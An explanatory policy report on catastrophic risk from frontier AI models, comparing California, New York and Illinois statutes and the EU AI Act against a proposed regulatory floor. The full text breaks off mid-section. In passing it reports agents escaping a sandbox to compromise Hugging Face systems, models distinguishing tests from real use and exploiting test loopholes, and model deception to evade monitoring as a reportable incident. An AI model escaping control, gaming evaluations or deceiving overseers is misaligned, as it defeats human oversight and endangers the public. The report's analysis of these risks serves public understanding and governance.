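# The missing regulatory floor on catastrophic risk in frontier AI development, and the case for minimum standards

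## Catastrophic risk, frontier developers and what a regulatory floor is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer questions in chemistry or law, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies build such models, and some of them have said publicly that their products could contribute to mass death or enormous damage. Critics of current law say that no binding rule stops a company from taking that risk. They propose minimum standards, often called a floor, that every developer of frontier models would have to meet. Opponents reply that existing law already does much of what these standards would do, or that the standards would protect the largest companies from competition, or that no agency could enforce them. Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a floor, because several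 kinds of rule resemble one.

### The models and the companies that build them

Developers train a frontier model rather than programming its abilities line by line. The model processes very large amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts its "weights", the strengths of its internal connections, when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Training of this kind creates a problem for regulators because nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, so any dangerous abilities may be discovered late.

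For that reason *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for rules of this kind, defines frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not anyone has found them yet. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too loose for a statute. A company needs to know before it starts work whether a law applies to it, so the American state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later adjustments. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, and the same laws count it as "large" once its yearly revenue passes $500 million.

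Estimates of the number of such companies vary. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) refer to five to ten firms in the United States, while the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, refers to roughly five labs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a longer list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found twelve companies with a published safety framework, meaning a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about them. The list included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese companies.

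### Three dangers, and where they arise

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that a model causes mass death or enormous damage. California's 2025 law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that other American bills use similar figures. The European Union uses a broader concept that includes disrupted infrastructure, environmental harm and violations of rights. California's threshold covers both an incident on the scale of a bad train crash and a pandemic from an engineered virus, which could differ in size by a factor of a million or more. An estimate of the probability of "catastrophe" therefore means little unless its author specifies the size of the event.

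The California definition covers only three kinds of incident, which also recur across the wider debate. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

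Evidence on biological and chemical weapons is indirect. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. They also found it hard to say how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds novices back. There is more evidence on cyberattacks. An AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models in their operations. Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. Amodei runs Anthropic, which built that model, so his statement acknowledges a risk from his company's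 own product but also, in a way, promotes its capabilities.

Assessments of loss of control have become outdated fastest. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently. In July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said that models had broken out of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that three things researchers had long warned about had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The breach was halted. The panel did not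 predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The Hugging Face breach also matters because it began during a developer's own testing. OpenAI was evaluating the agents when they broke in, and no customer was involved. Risk can also arise during training, when a model acquires its dangerous properties and when, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, people are least able to measure them. It can arise from internal use, when a developer runs a model inside the company without releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a misaligned model to build its successors or monitor its own cybersecurity, which would spread the flaw into everything downstream. They also point to dangers that are not properties of a model, such as a foreign government stealing a badly guarded algorithm.

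Once a model is released, outsiders can use it, and some will find ways around its safeguards. If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A careful developer tests for these risks before release, but testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go undetected.

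### Five conditions

A regulatory floor is a binding rule that makes it unlawful to take risks above some level, whether or not harm has occurred and regardless of the developer's own policy. The floor sets a minimum standard, which is the risk level, safeguard or test result that every covered developer must meet. A rule must meet five conditions to count as a floor.

1. It is binding in law.
2. It sets a level of safety, and not only a procedure.
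3. It applies before harm occurs.
4. It covers every developer able to cause the harm.
5. Somebody can enforce it.

Hardly anyone disputes the need for enforcement, though many doubt it is feasible here. The other conditions all have critics, who disagree most sharply about the level and the timing.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out, it creates no legal requirement, no penalty and no supervising agency, so it is not a regulatory floor. Some people think such a promise is better than a binding rule. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praised the accord's flexibility and noted that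 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, might punish a company that broke its public word. Even if it did, the commission would be enforcing a promise whose content the company chose, and rivals that promised less would be held to less. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the adoption problem: competition over safety can push companies to improve without ensuring that all of them are safe enough. Its example is that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

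A required level of safety is hard to define. *Safety standards*, an online essay, defines a safety standard as a triggering condition plus the obligations that follow from it. In its example, if a system can replicate itself autonomously, its developer must spend at least 5% of the training costs on security audits over a month before deploying it. A company could spend the money, learn that its security was poor, and deploy the system anyway. The example requires an input, whereas a level would be a result, such as withstanding a specified kind of attack. Of the four minimum practices that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, three are procedures (risk assessment, outside scrutiny and monitoring after release). The other, a standard protocol that ties the decision to deploy to the assessed risk, could contain a level, but only if someone other than the developer writes the protocol.

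*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that almost all current AI standards are procedural, and contrasts them with aviation, where experts settled on a tolerable failure rate of one in a billion. Nothing comparable exists for frontier models. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has offered a ceiling of 1% existential risk per company per month as an example.

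A serious argument against fixing a level yet is that nobody can measure one. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to find out how large the risks are and how to detect them. A duty to take reasonable care is a middle position. It sets a level, since a court can find that a company fell short of it, but the company may not learn what the level was until afterwards. Such a duty meets the condition weakly, and how weakly depends on whether anyone can invoke it before an accident.

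People who agree on nearly everything else disagree about timing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants much stricter control of AI, has drafted a model bill for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was not careless. The institute presents the bill as a strong incentive to make models safe before release. Liability does work that way on a prudent company, but it leaves the release lawful and gives no official the means to stop it, so on the definition used here it is an alternative to a floor. The Cato Institute, by contrast, worries that rules set in advance tend to be overly prescriptive and to harm innovation. Amodei took this worry seriously enough in 2023 and 2024 to favour transparency laws, because he thought that regulators lacked the information to target rules well and that a technology's effects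 are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. By June 2026 he had concluded that the risks were clear enough for binding rules, including the power to block a release. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the evidence dilemma, because early rules may be useless or harmful but conclusive evidence may arrive too late.

Coverage depends on how a rule is drafted as well as on the principle behind it. A threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to state, but Ball and Ramakrishnan show that it can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. They would instead apply the rules to companies, for instance any that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This would cover a large developer's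 small models but not a dangerous model from a small developer. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and left that to later legislation. Developers abroad are another gap. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body whose rules would apply to frontier models from any country, but as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* noted, the plan did not explain how an American body would compel Chinese companies to submit. No real rule will achieve complete coverage, so what matters is which developers it leaves out and how dangerous they are.

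Enforcement requires someone who can discover a breach and someone who can act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology said a proposed federal check on releases would bind only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, could keep up with every new model. Discovery is the weaker part of enforcement because the developer holds most of the information. Without outside assurance, the floor rests on "developer-made promises", according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

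### Rules that resemble a floor

Capital requirements are a regulatory floor in banking. A bank must get at least a minimum share of its funding from its owners' capital, however safe its managers believe its loans to be. If the share drops too low, the supervisor can restrict dividends or close the bank before any depositor has lost money. Six other kinds of rule are similar to this one.

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report something, but not to reach any level of safety. For example, new cars in the United States carry a label with star ratings from government crash tests. The label helps buyers avoid a one-star car, but manufacturers may still sell it.

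When the law requires a company to follow its own policy, the company still chooses what the policy says. A car maker's warranty works similarly. The maker doesn't have to promise ten years of free repairs, but once it does, it must provide them, though it can offer only five years on next year's cars. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to rules of this type because a company can commit itself to almost nothing and can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy.

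Liability after harm lets a driver sue the manufacturer after faulty brakes cause a crash. Its ordinary form is negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. According to an analysis in Lawfare, negligence law already applies to frontier developers whose systems cause physical harm or property damage, and courts often treat a company's violation of a statute meant to prevent the harm that occurred as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A floor that made some releases unlawful would therefore also make lawsuits easier to win.

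Licensing prohibits an activity until the regulator approves it, as with the sale of a new medicine. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank paper in favour of mandatory vetting, groups cars with medicines and nuclear energy as products that the United States regulates before they reach the public. But an American car maker certifies for itself that a new model meets the federal safety standards and then starts selling; the government tests some cars later and can order a recall. Cars and medicines both have a floor, but only medicines need a licence. A licence can also exist without a floor, if the agency checks only that the forms are complete. Anderljung and colleagues treat licensing and supervision by an agency as two ways of enforcing the same standards, which seems right. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a licence can attach to a product, as with a drug, or to a firm, as in much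 bank regulation, and they think that frontier AI, where the products change constantly, is closer to banking.

A ban prohibits an activity however carefully people do it. For example, petrol stations may not sell leaded petrol for road cars, even to careful drivers. A regulatory floor allows the activity for anyone who can meet a minimum standard. If no frontier AI developer can yet show that it meets that standard, the floor works as a ban until one can.

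Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, can turn a national minimum into the maximum a state may require. American car safety is again an example. Where a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, no state may impose a different standard on that aspect for cars in general, though manufacturers may still build safer cars. The public loses little if the federal standard is demanding. But if a federal law required only disclosure, pre-emption could rule out a regulatory floor anywhere in the country. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes forbidding any pre-emption of state frontier laws unless the federal law first meets a list of minimum conditions, and keeping pre-emption narrow even then.

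### Three test cases

Definitions like these are easier to judge against concrete conduct, so this section uses three invented cases. Later sections apply actual laws to each one.

In the 2% release, a developer estimates a 2% chance that releasing its new model will lead to a catastrophe. It publishes the estimate, with its reasoning, and releases the model.

In the weakened policy case, a developer's safety framework promises that it will release a model only after an outside team has cleared it for biological risk. A month before a planned release, the developer replaces this with a promise to consider the outside team's advice. It publishes the new text and releases the model without clearance.

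A developer could train its most capable system yet and never release it. The developer could run thousands of copies internally to do AI research, including research on the next model.

| Kind of rule | The 2% release | The weakened policy | The unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Lawful | Lawful once the new text is public | Lawful; the developer owes a report only if the duty extends to internal use |
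| Duty to follow one's own policy | Lawful, unless the policy set a limit below 2% | Lawful; the new text is now the yardstick | Lawful, unless the policy restricts internal use |
| Liability after harm | Lawful; the developer may pay if catastrophe follows | Lawful; the change may become evidence in court | Lawful; the developer may pay if the model does damage |
| Licence to release | Unlawful without approval; the agency judges the 2% | Unlawful without approval; the policy matters only if the agency relies on it | Lawful; there is no release to license |
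| Ban on frontier models | Unlawful at any estimate | Unlawful under either policy | Unlawful if the ban extends to training or use |
| Regulatory floor | Unlawful if the limit is below 2% | Unlawful if the remaining safeguards fall short of the minimum | Unlawful if the internal risk exceeds the limit |
| Pre-emptive national maximum | As the federal rule has it; no state may be stricter | As the federal rule has it; no state may be stricter | As the federal rule has it; no state may be stricter |

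A developer that releases a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe can fully comply with a disclosure duty by telling the public about the risk, and the public can do nothing with the information except worry or complain. Liability affects the same developer through its expected costs. If the catastrophe would do $1 billion of damage, a 2% chance of it costs the developer $20 million on average, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions it spent on the model. The incentive is weakest, relative to the harm, when the harm is largest, because the owners can lose no more than the company. If the damage would be $1 trillion and the company is worth $100 billion, the average harm to the world is $20 billion, but the owners' average loss is at most $2 billion.

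A floor that limited risk to 1% per release would make this release unlawful, but it would also discourage honest estimates. The developer wrote down 2% because it faced no penalty for being honest. Under the limit, it would have a reason to arrive at 0.9% or to make no estimate. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar concern about rules that apply only to models with known dangerous properties, since developers would have a reason to avoid looking for those properties. A floor therefore needs either an independent evaluator to test the model or audit the developer, or a standard that is easier to observe than a probability, such as a required safeguard.

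The weakened policy shows the difference between a regulatory floor and a rule against backsliding, which people easily confuse. A floor sets the same minimum whether a developer is strengthening or weakening its policy. If the old promise went far beyond the minimum and the new one still exceeds it, the change is lawful, however cynical the timing. If the minimum itself requires outside clearance for biological risk, the developer must get that clearance regardless of its new policy. A legislature could also require notice before any weakening takes effect, which would allow time for protest, or require an agency's consent. Requiring consent would hold each developer to its own past promises, which penalises those that promised most.

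The unreleased model is the hardest of the three to cover with rules borrowed from consumer products. Crash standards and drug approvals apply when a product goes on sale, and an unreleased model is not on sale. A licence for releases would not cover it either, however capable the system is. The five conditions do cover it, because they refer to developers able to cause the harm and do not mention customers, but a legislature that wanted this result would have to attach the obligation explicitly to training or internal use. It would also need a way to learn that the model exists, since a model running in a company's own data centre may be known only to its staff.

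## What the American state laws require of frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three impose duties on developers before any harm occurs, but none sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Two earlier texts loosely set such a level, but California's governor vetoed one in 2024, and New York replaced the other about three months after its governor signed it.

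### California's SB 53

Under SB 53's main requirement, large frontier developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.

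The developer decides its own approach, including its thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before a September hearing, acknowledged that the bill prescribes no particular standards. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by stating that it uses none.

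A large developer must review its framework once a year and can change it at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. A weaker policy can therefore apply for up to a month before anyone outside the company reads it. No agency has to approve the change, and the statute sets no test that the justification must pass.

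Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years.

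Frontier developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft or alteration of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result, and the same applies to loss of control over a model. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only incident that need not involve harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face injured nobody, it would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived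 their developer in the process.

SB 53 covers models that a company never releases. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the committee's analysis.

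The ban on misleading statements constrains developers more than the rest of the act does, because they can't set its terms themselves. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that privately estimated a 2% chance of catastrophe and publicly called the risk negligible would break the law. The ban has less effect on a company that never made an estimate, since it would have less to hide. The act also protects employees responsible for addressing safety incidents if they tell the state's Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger, which is one way an official might learn of a false statement.

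Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, though several violations could add up. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The act also gives courts no specific power to stop a release.

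### The bans that did not survive

SB 53 was California's second attempt. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) contains its text. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that would meet a duty of reasonable care. The developer could not then release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

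The bill had stronger enforcement than SB 53. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction without waiting for an accident, and yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

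SB 1047 met the five conditions set out earlier for a regulatory floor, but its level was vague because it relied on the word "unreasonable" rather than a number. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety protocol with those of developers with comparably powerful models. If those developers had all taken large risks, a large risk would have looked more reasonable.

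Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that it might have to act alone.

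The objection about context seems weak for catastrophic risk, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window. The objection about size is stronger, as OpenAI's small but capable o1-mini showed. Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test. His two decisions are consistent, because a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers only light duties, but they suggest that the weight of the duties mattered more than how the bill selected companies. Supporters of SB 1047 thought the delay itself was dangerous. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might materialise quickly.

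SB 53 started out less demanding than SB 1047, and legislators weakened it further to answer opponents. According to the committee's analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

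New York came closer to keeping a limit on deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025. Under the version she signed, a developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models could not deploy one if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

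Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Her opening proposal was nearly identical to SB 53, City & State New York (2025) reported, and legislators won back a few stronger terms. The amendment became law on March 27, 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026). The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so its ban on unreasonable risk was in force for about a week at most.

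The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither the release ban nor the duty to prevent unreasonable risk, and it no longer mentions injunctions. The amendment also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. An earlier print of the bill had required yearly outside audits, but legislators had already dropped that requirement before the bill passed.

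The provisions New York kept are slightly stricter than California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each matter. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation, and any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries needs its agreement. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This is registration rather than licensing, because the items the act lists for the statement are the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no safety test on which to refuse it.

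Technology industry lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform so that companies know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the compromise as a step towards less patchwork regulation in the absence of federal action. Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, defended it, saying that he and his colleagues had defeated attempts to wipe out the bill and had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation. He meant a minimum for future laws, but the amended act sets no minimum for a developer's conduct.

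Uniformity is a good reason for states to adopt the same rule, but it doesn't show that they should adopt the weaker of the two. It also raises a fair question about whether New York alone should decide which models are too dangerous to release. Developers can't easily keep a general-purpose model out of a single state, so New York's ban might have worked as a national one. That is a reason to prefer a federal limit, though none existed in 2026.

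| Text | Bans release above some level of risk | Outside audit | Incident report due | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes, "unreasonable risk" | Yearly from 2026 | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Yes, "unreasonable risk" | None | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
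| California SB 53 | No | None | 15 days | $1 million | In force |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework duty from 2028 |

### Illinois and the auditors

Illinois restored one of the requirements that California and New York had dropped, a yearly audit by an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, otherwise copies most of California's SB 53. It uses the same damage threshold, including the figure of more than $1 billion in property damage, though some press reports misstate it. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham &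 Watkins, describes the audit requirement as having no equivalent in California or New York law.

The auditor checks compliance with the part of the act that contains the framework and disclosure duties. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. One of the duties is to comply with the framework, so the auditor must check whether the company did what it promised. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the promises were adequate or whether the model is safe, so an auditor could certify full compliance by a developer with very loose thresholds.

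The act partly protects the audit's independence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and it gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can require it to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and restrict its note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

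The developer can be fined for failing to commission an audit or for breaking its own framework, but not for a bad audit alone. A critical report could still help the Attorney General prove that the developer broke its framework. This improves on California's arrangement, where an official who suspects a breach has to rely on the company's own publications and on employees who come forward.

Incident reporting and registration requirements take effect with the Illinois act on January 1, 2027, but developers need not have a framework or commission audits until January 1, 2028. Because these two duties begin on the same day, the first auditors will have no earlier year of compliance with an Illinois framework to examine.

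Pritzker presented the law as part of a state-led substitute for federal rules. At the signing, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many of them were captive to interests that profit from the lack of regulation, the Daily Herald reported. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, stressed putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. The statement also says the law aims to establish safety standards. The law sets standards for auditors and deadlines for reports, but no standard for how safe a model must be.

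California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from September 2026, regulate the auditors of AI systems but do not require any developer to hire one. These rules may still improve the audits that companies commission voluntarily, and a later legislature could build on them to make audits compulsory. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, of September 18, 2026, does not add an audit requirement for developers, because an executive order directs the state's own agencies and, outside a declared emergency, can't create new obligations for private companies.

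### The three test cases under state law

The developer in the 2% release could lawfully proceed in all three states, as long as its own framework set no limit below 2%. California would require it to publish a summary of the assessment and its result by the time of release, which it has already done. New York will have the same rule from January 2027. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor would later confirm that the developer had followed its procedures. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would each have let the Attorney General ask a court to block the release as an unreasonable risk. The developer might have replied that the model's benefits justified a 2% risk, and no one can be sure how a court would have ruled, but the developer would have had to persuade someone outside the company.

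The weakened policy is lawful too. The developer published the new text before the release, so it needed only to add a justification within 30 days. It would have broken the law if it had released the model first and changed the policy afterwards. If the real reason for the change was the launch date, claiming that new evidence had made outside clearance unnecessary could violate the ban on misleading statements. The developer could avoid this by giving the real reason, because the statute does not require a good one. An Illinois auditor would compare the release with the framework in force at the time and find no deviation.

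State laws cover unreleased models better than rules borrowed from consumer product regulation would. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it ever sells access. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, and the developer must send the state summaries of any assessments of the risk from that use. Officials could therefore learn that thousands of copies of an unreleased model were doing AI research, but the state laws give them no specific power to intervene. SB 1047 would have counted that research as a use beyond training and evaluation, so its ban on unreasonable risk would have applied.

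The revenue test also creates a gap. A company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model without selling anything. With revenue below $500 million, it would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to produce a framework or internal-use summaries. A developer that plans never to release its models is more likely than most to be in this position. The original RAISE Act avoided the problem by measuring a developer's spending on computing.

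### Whether a duty to keep one's own promises is a partial floor

Defenders of these laws can argue that the duty to comply with a published framework already amounts to a partial safety floor. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain biological threshold without specified safeguards. While that framework is in force, a release without the safeguards is unlawful, and the Attorney General can sue before anyone is hurt. The duty matters most in the last week before a launch, when managers may want to skip a test. A safety employee can then object that skipping it would be illegal, and has legal protection for reporting it.

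On this view, the law also keeps frameworks from losing their content over time. Every large developer must address the same ten matters, even developers that were slow to publish anything voluntarily. A developer that weakens a commitment must explain why in public, where competitors, customers and legislators can read the explanation. The ban on misleading statements makes it risky to publish an impressive framework without following it.

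A floor must hold whatever the developer's own policy says, but this duty depends entirely on that policy. Two companies might have identical models and safeguards. If one promised outside clearance and skipped it, while the other promised only to consider outside advice, only the first has broken the law, although the public faces the same risk from both. A company's lawyers would therefore advise it to promise less or in vaguer terms.

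The reply is right about the definition. These laws are binding, apply before harm and have an enforcer, but they don't set a level of safety, and their coverage depends on revenue. They do still restrain developers, by making it unlawful to depart from their frameworks secretly or in haste, which is how some serious mistakes happen. How much this helps depends on how readily developers rewrite those frameworks when a release is at stake.

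The first of the ten matters, how the developer incorporates national and international standards into its framework, could bring the laws closer to a floor. If a recognised body published a demanding standard for biological safeguards, for example, every large developer would have to explain publicly how it dealt with that standard. A developer could still say that it had decided not to follow it. To remove that option, a legislature would have to require compliance with the standard itself. New York's new office can't do this on its own, because the act lets it add requirements only on reporting and publication.

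## The European Union's AI Act and the rules of other countries

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest counterexample to the claim that no binding rule stops frontier developers from taking catastrophic risks. It requires them to reduce those risks, whereas California's SB 53 requires them to describe and follow their own approach. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to fine a developer or demand that it withdraw a model. But the act sets no numerical limit on risk, and the code of practice that most large developers have signed lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

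### Which models the act covers

The act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it includes catastrophes along with much smaller harms.

One of the two ways a model can enter this category is by having "high impact capabilities". Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 51 from the official text as amended in July 2026. Under that article, any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to have these capabilities. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, the developer generally can't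 do so by pointing to its safeguards, because a well-guarded model still presents a systemic risk, even if that risk is acceptable.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. At least on paper, this deals with small but capable models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. The act has no revenue test, and it does not exempt models with systemic risk when their weights are published. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act applies to companies that place models on the EU market wherever they are based, including in the United States or China.

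The transitional rules also leave a gap. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 do not have to comply until August 2, 2027. The Commission treats every version that a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model, because it has found no reliable way to tell a minor update from a new model. A product launched under a new name in late 2026 could therefore benefit from the delay if an earlier version from the same training run was on the market before the 2025 cutoff. The Commission acknowledges this and adds that establishing whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details.

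### The duty to mitigate

Article 55 imposes four duties on the developer of a model with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

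Article 55 requires mitigation, so a company that accurately described a grave risk and did nothing about it would violate the article. But it does not specify how far the risk must fall. On the weakest reading, any reduction would be enough, however dangerous the model remained. On a stronger reading, the developer must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which somebody has to define.

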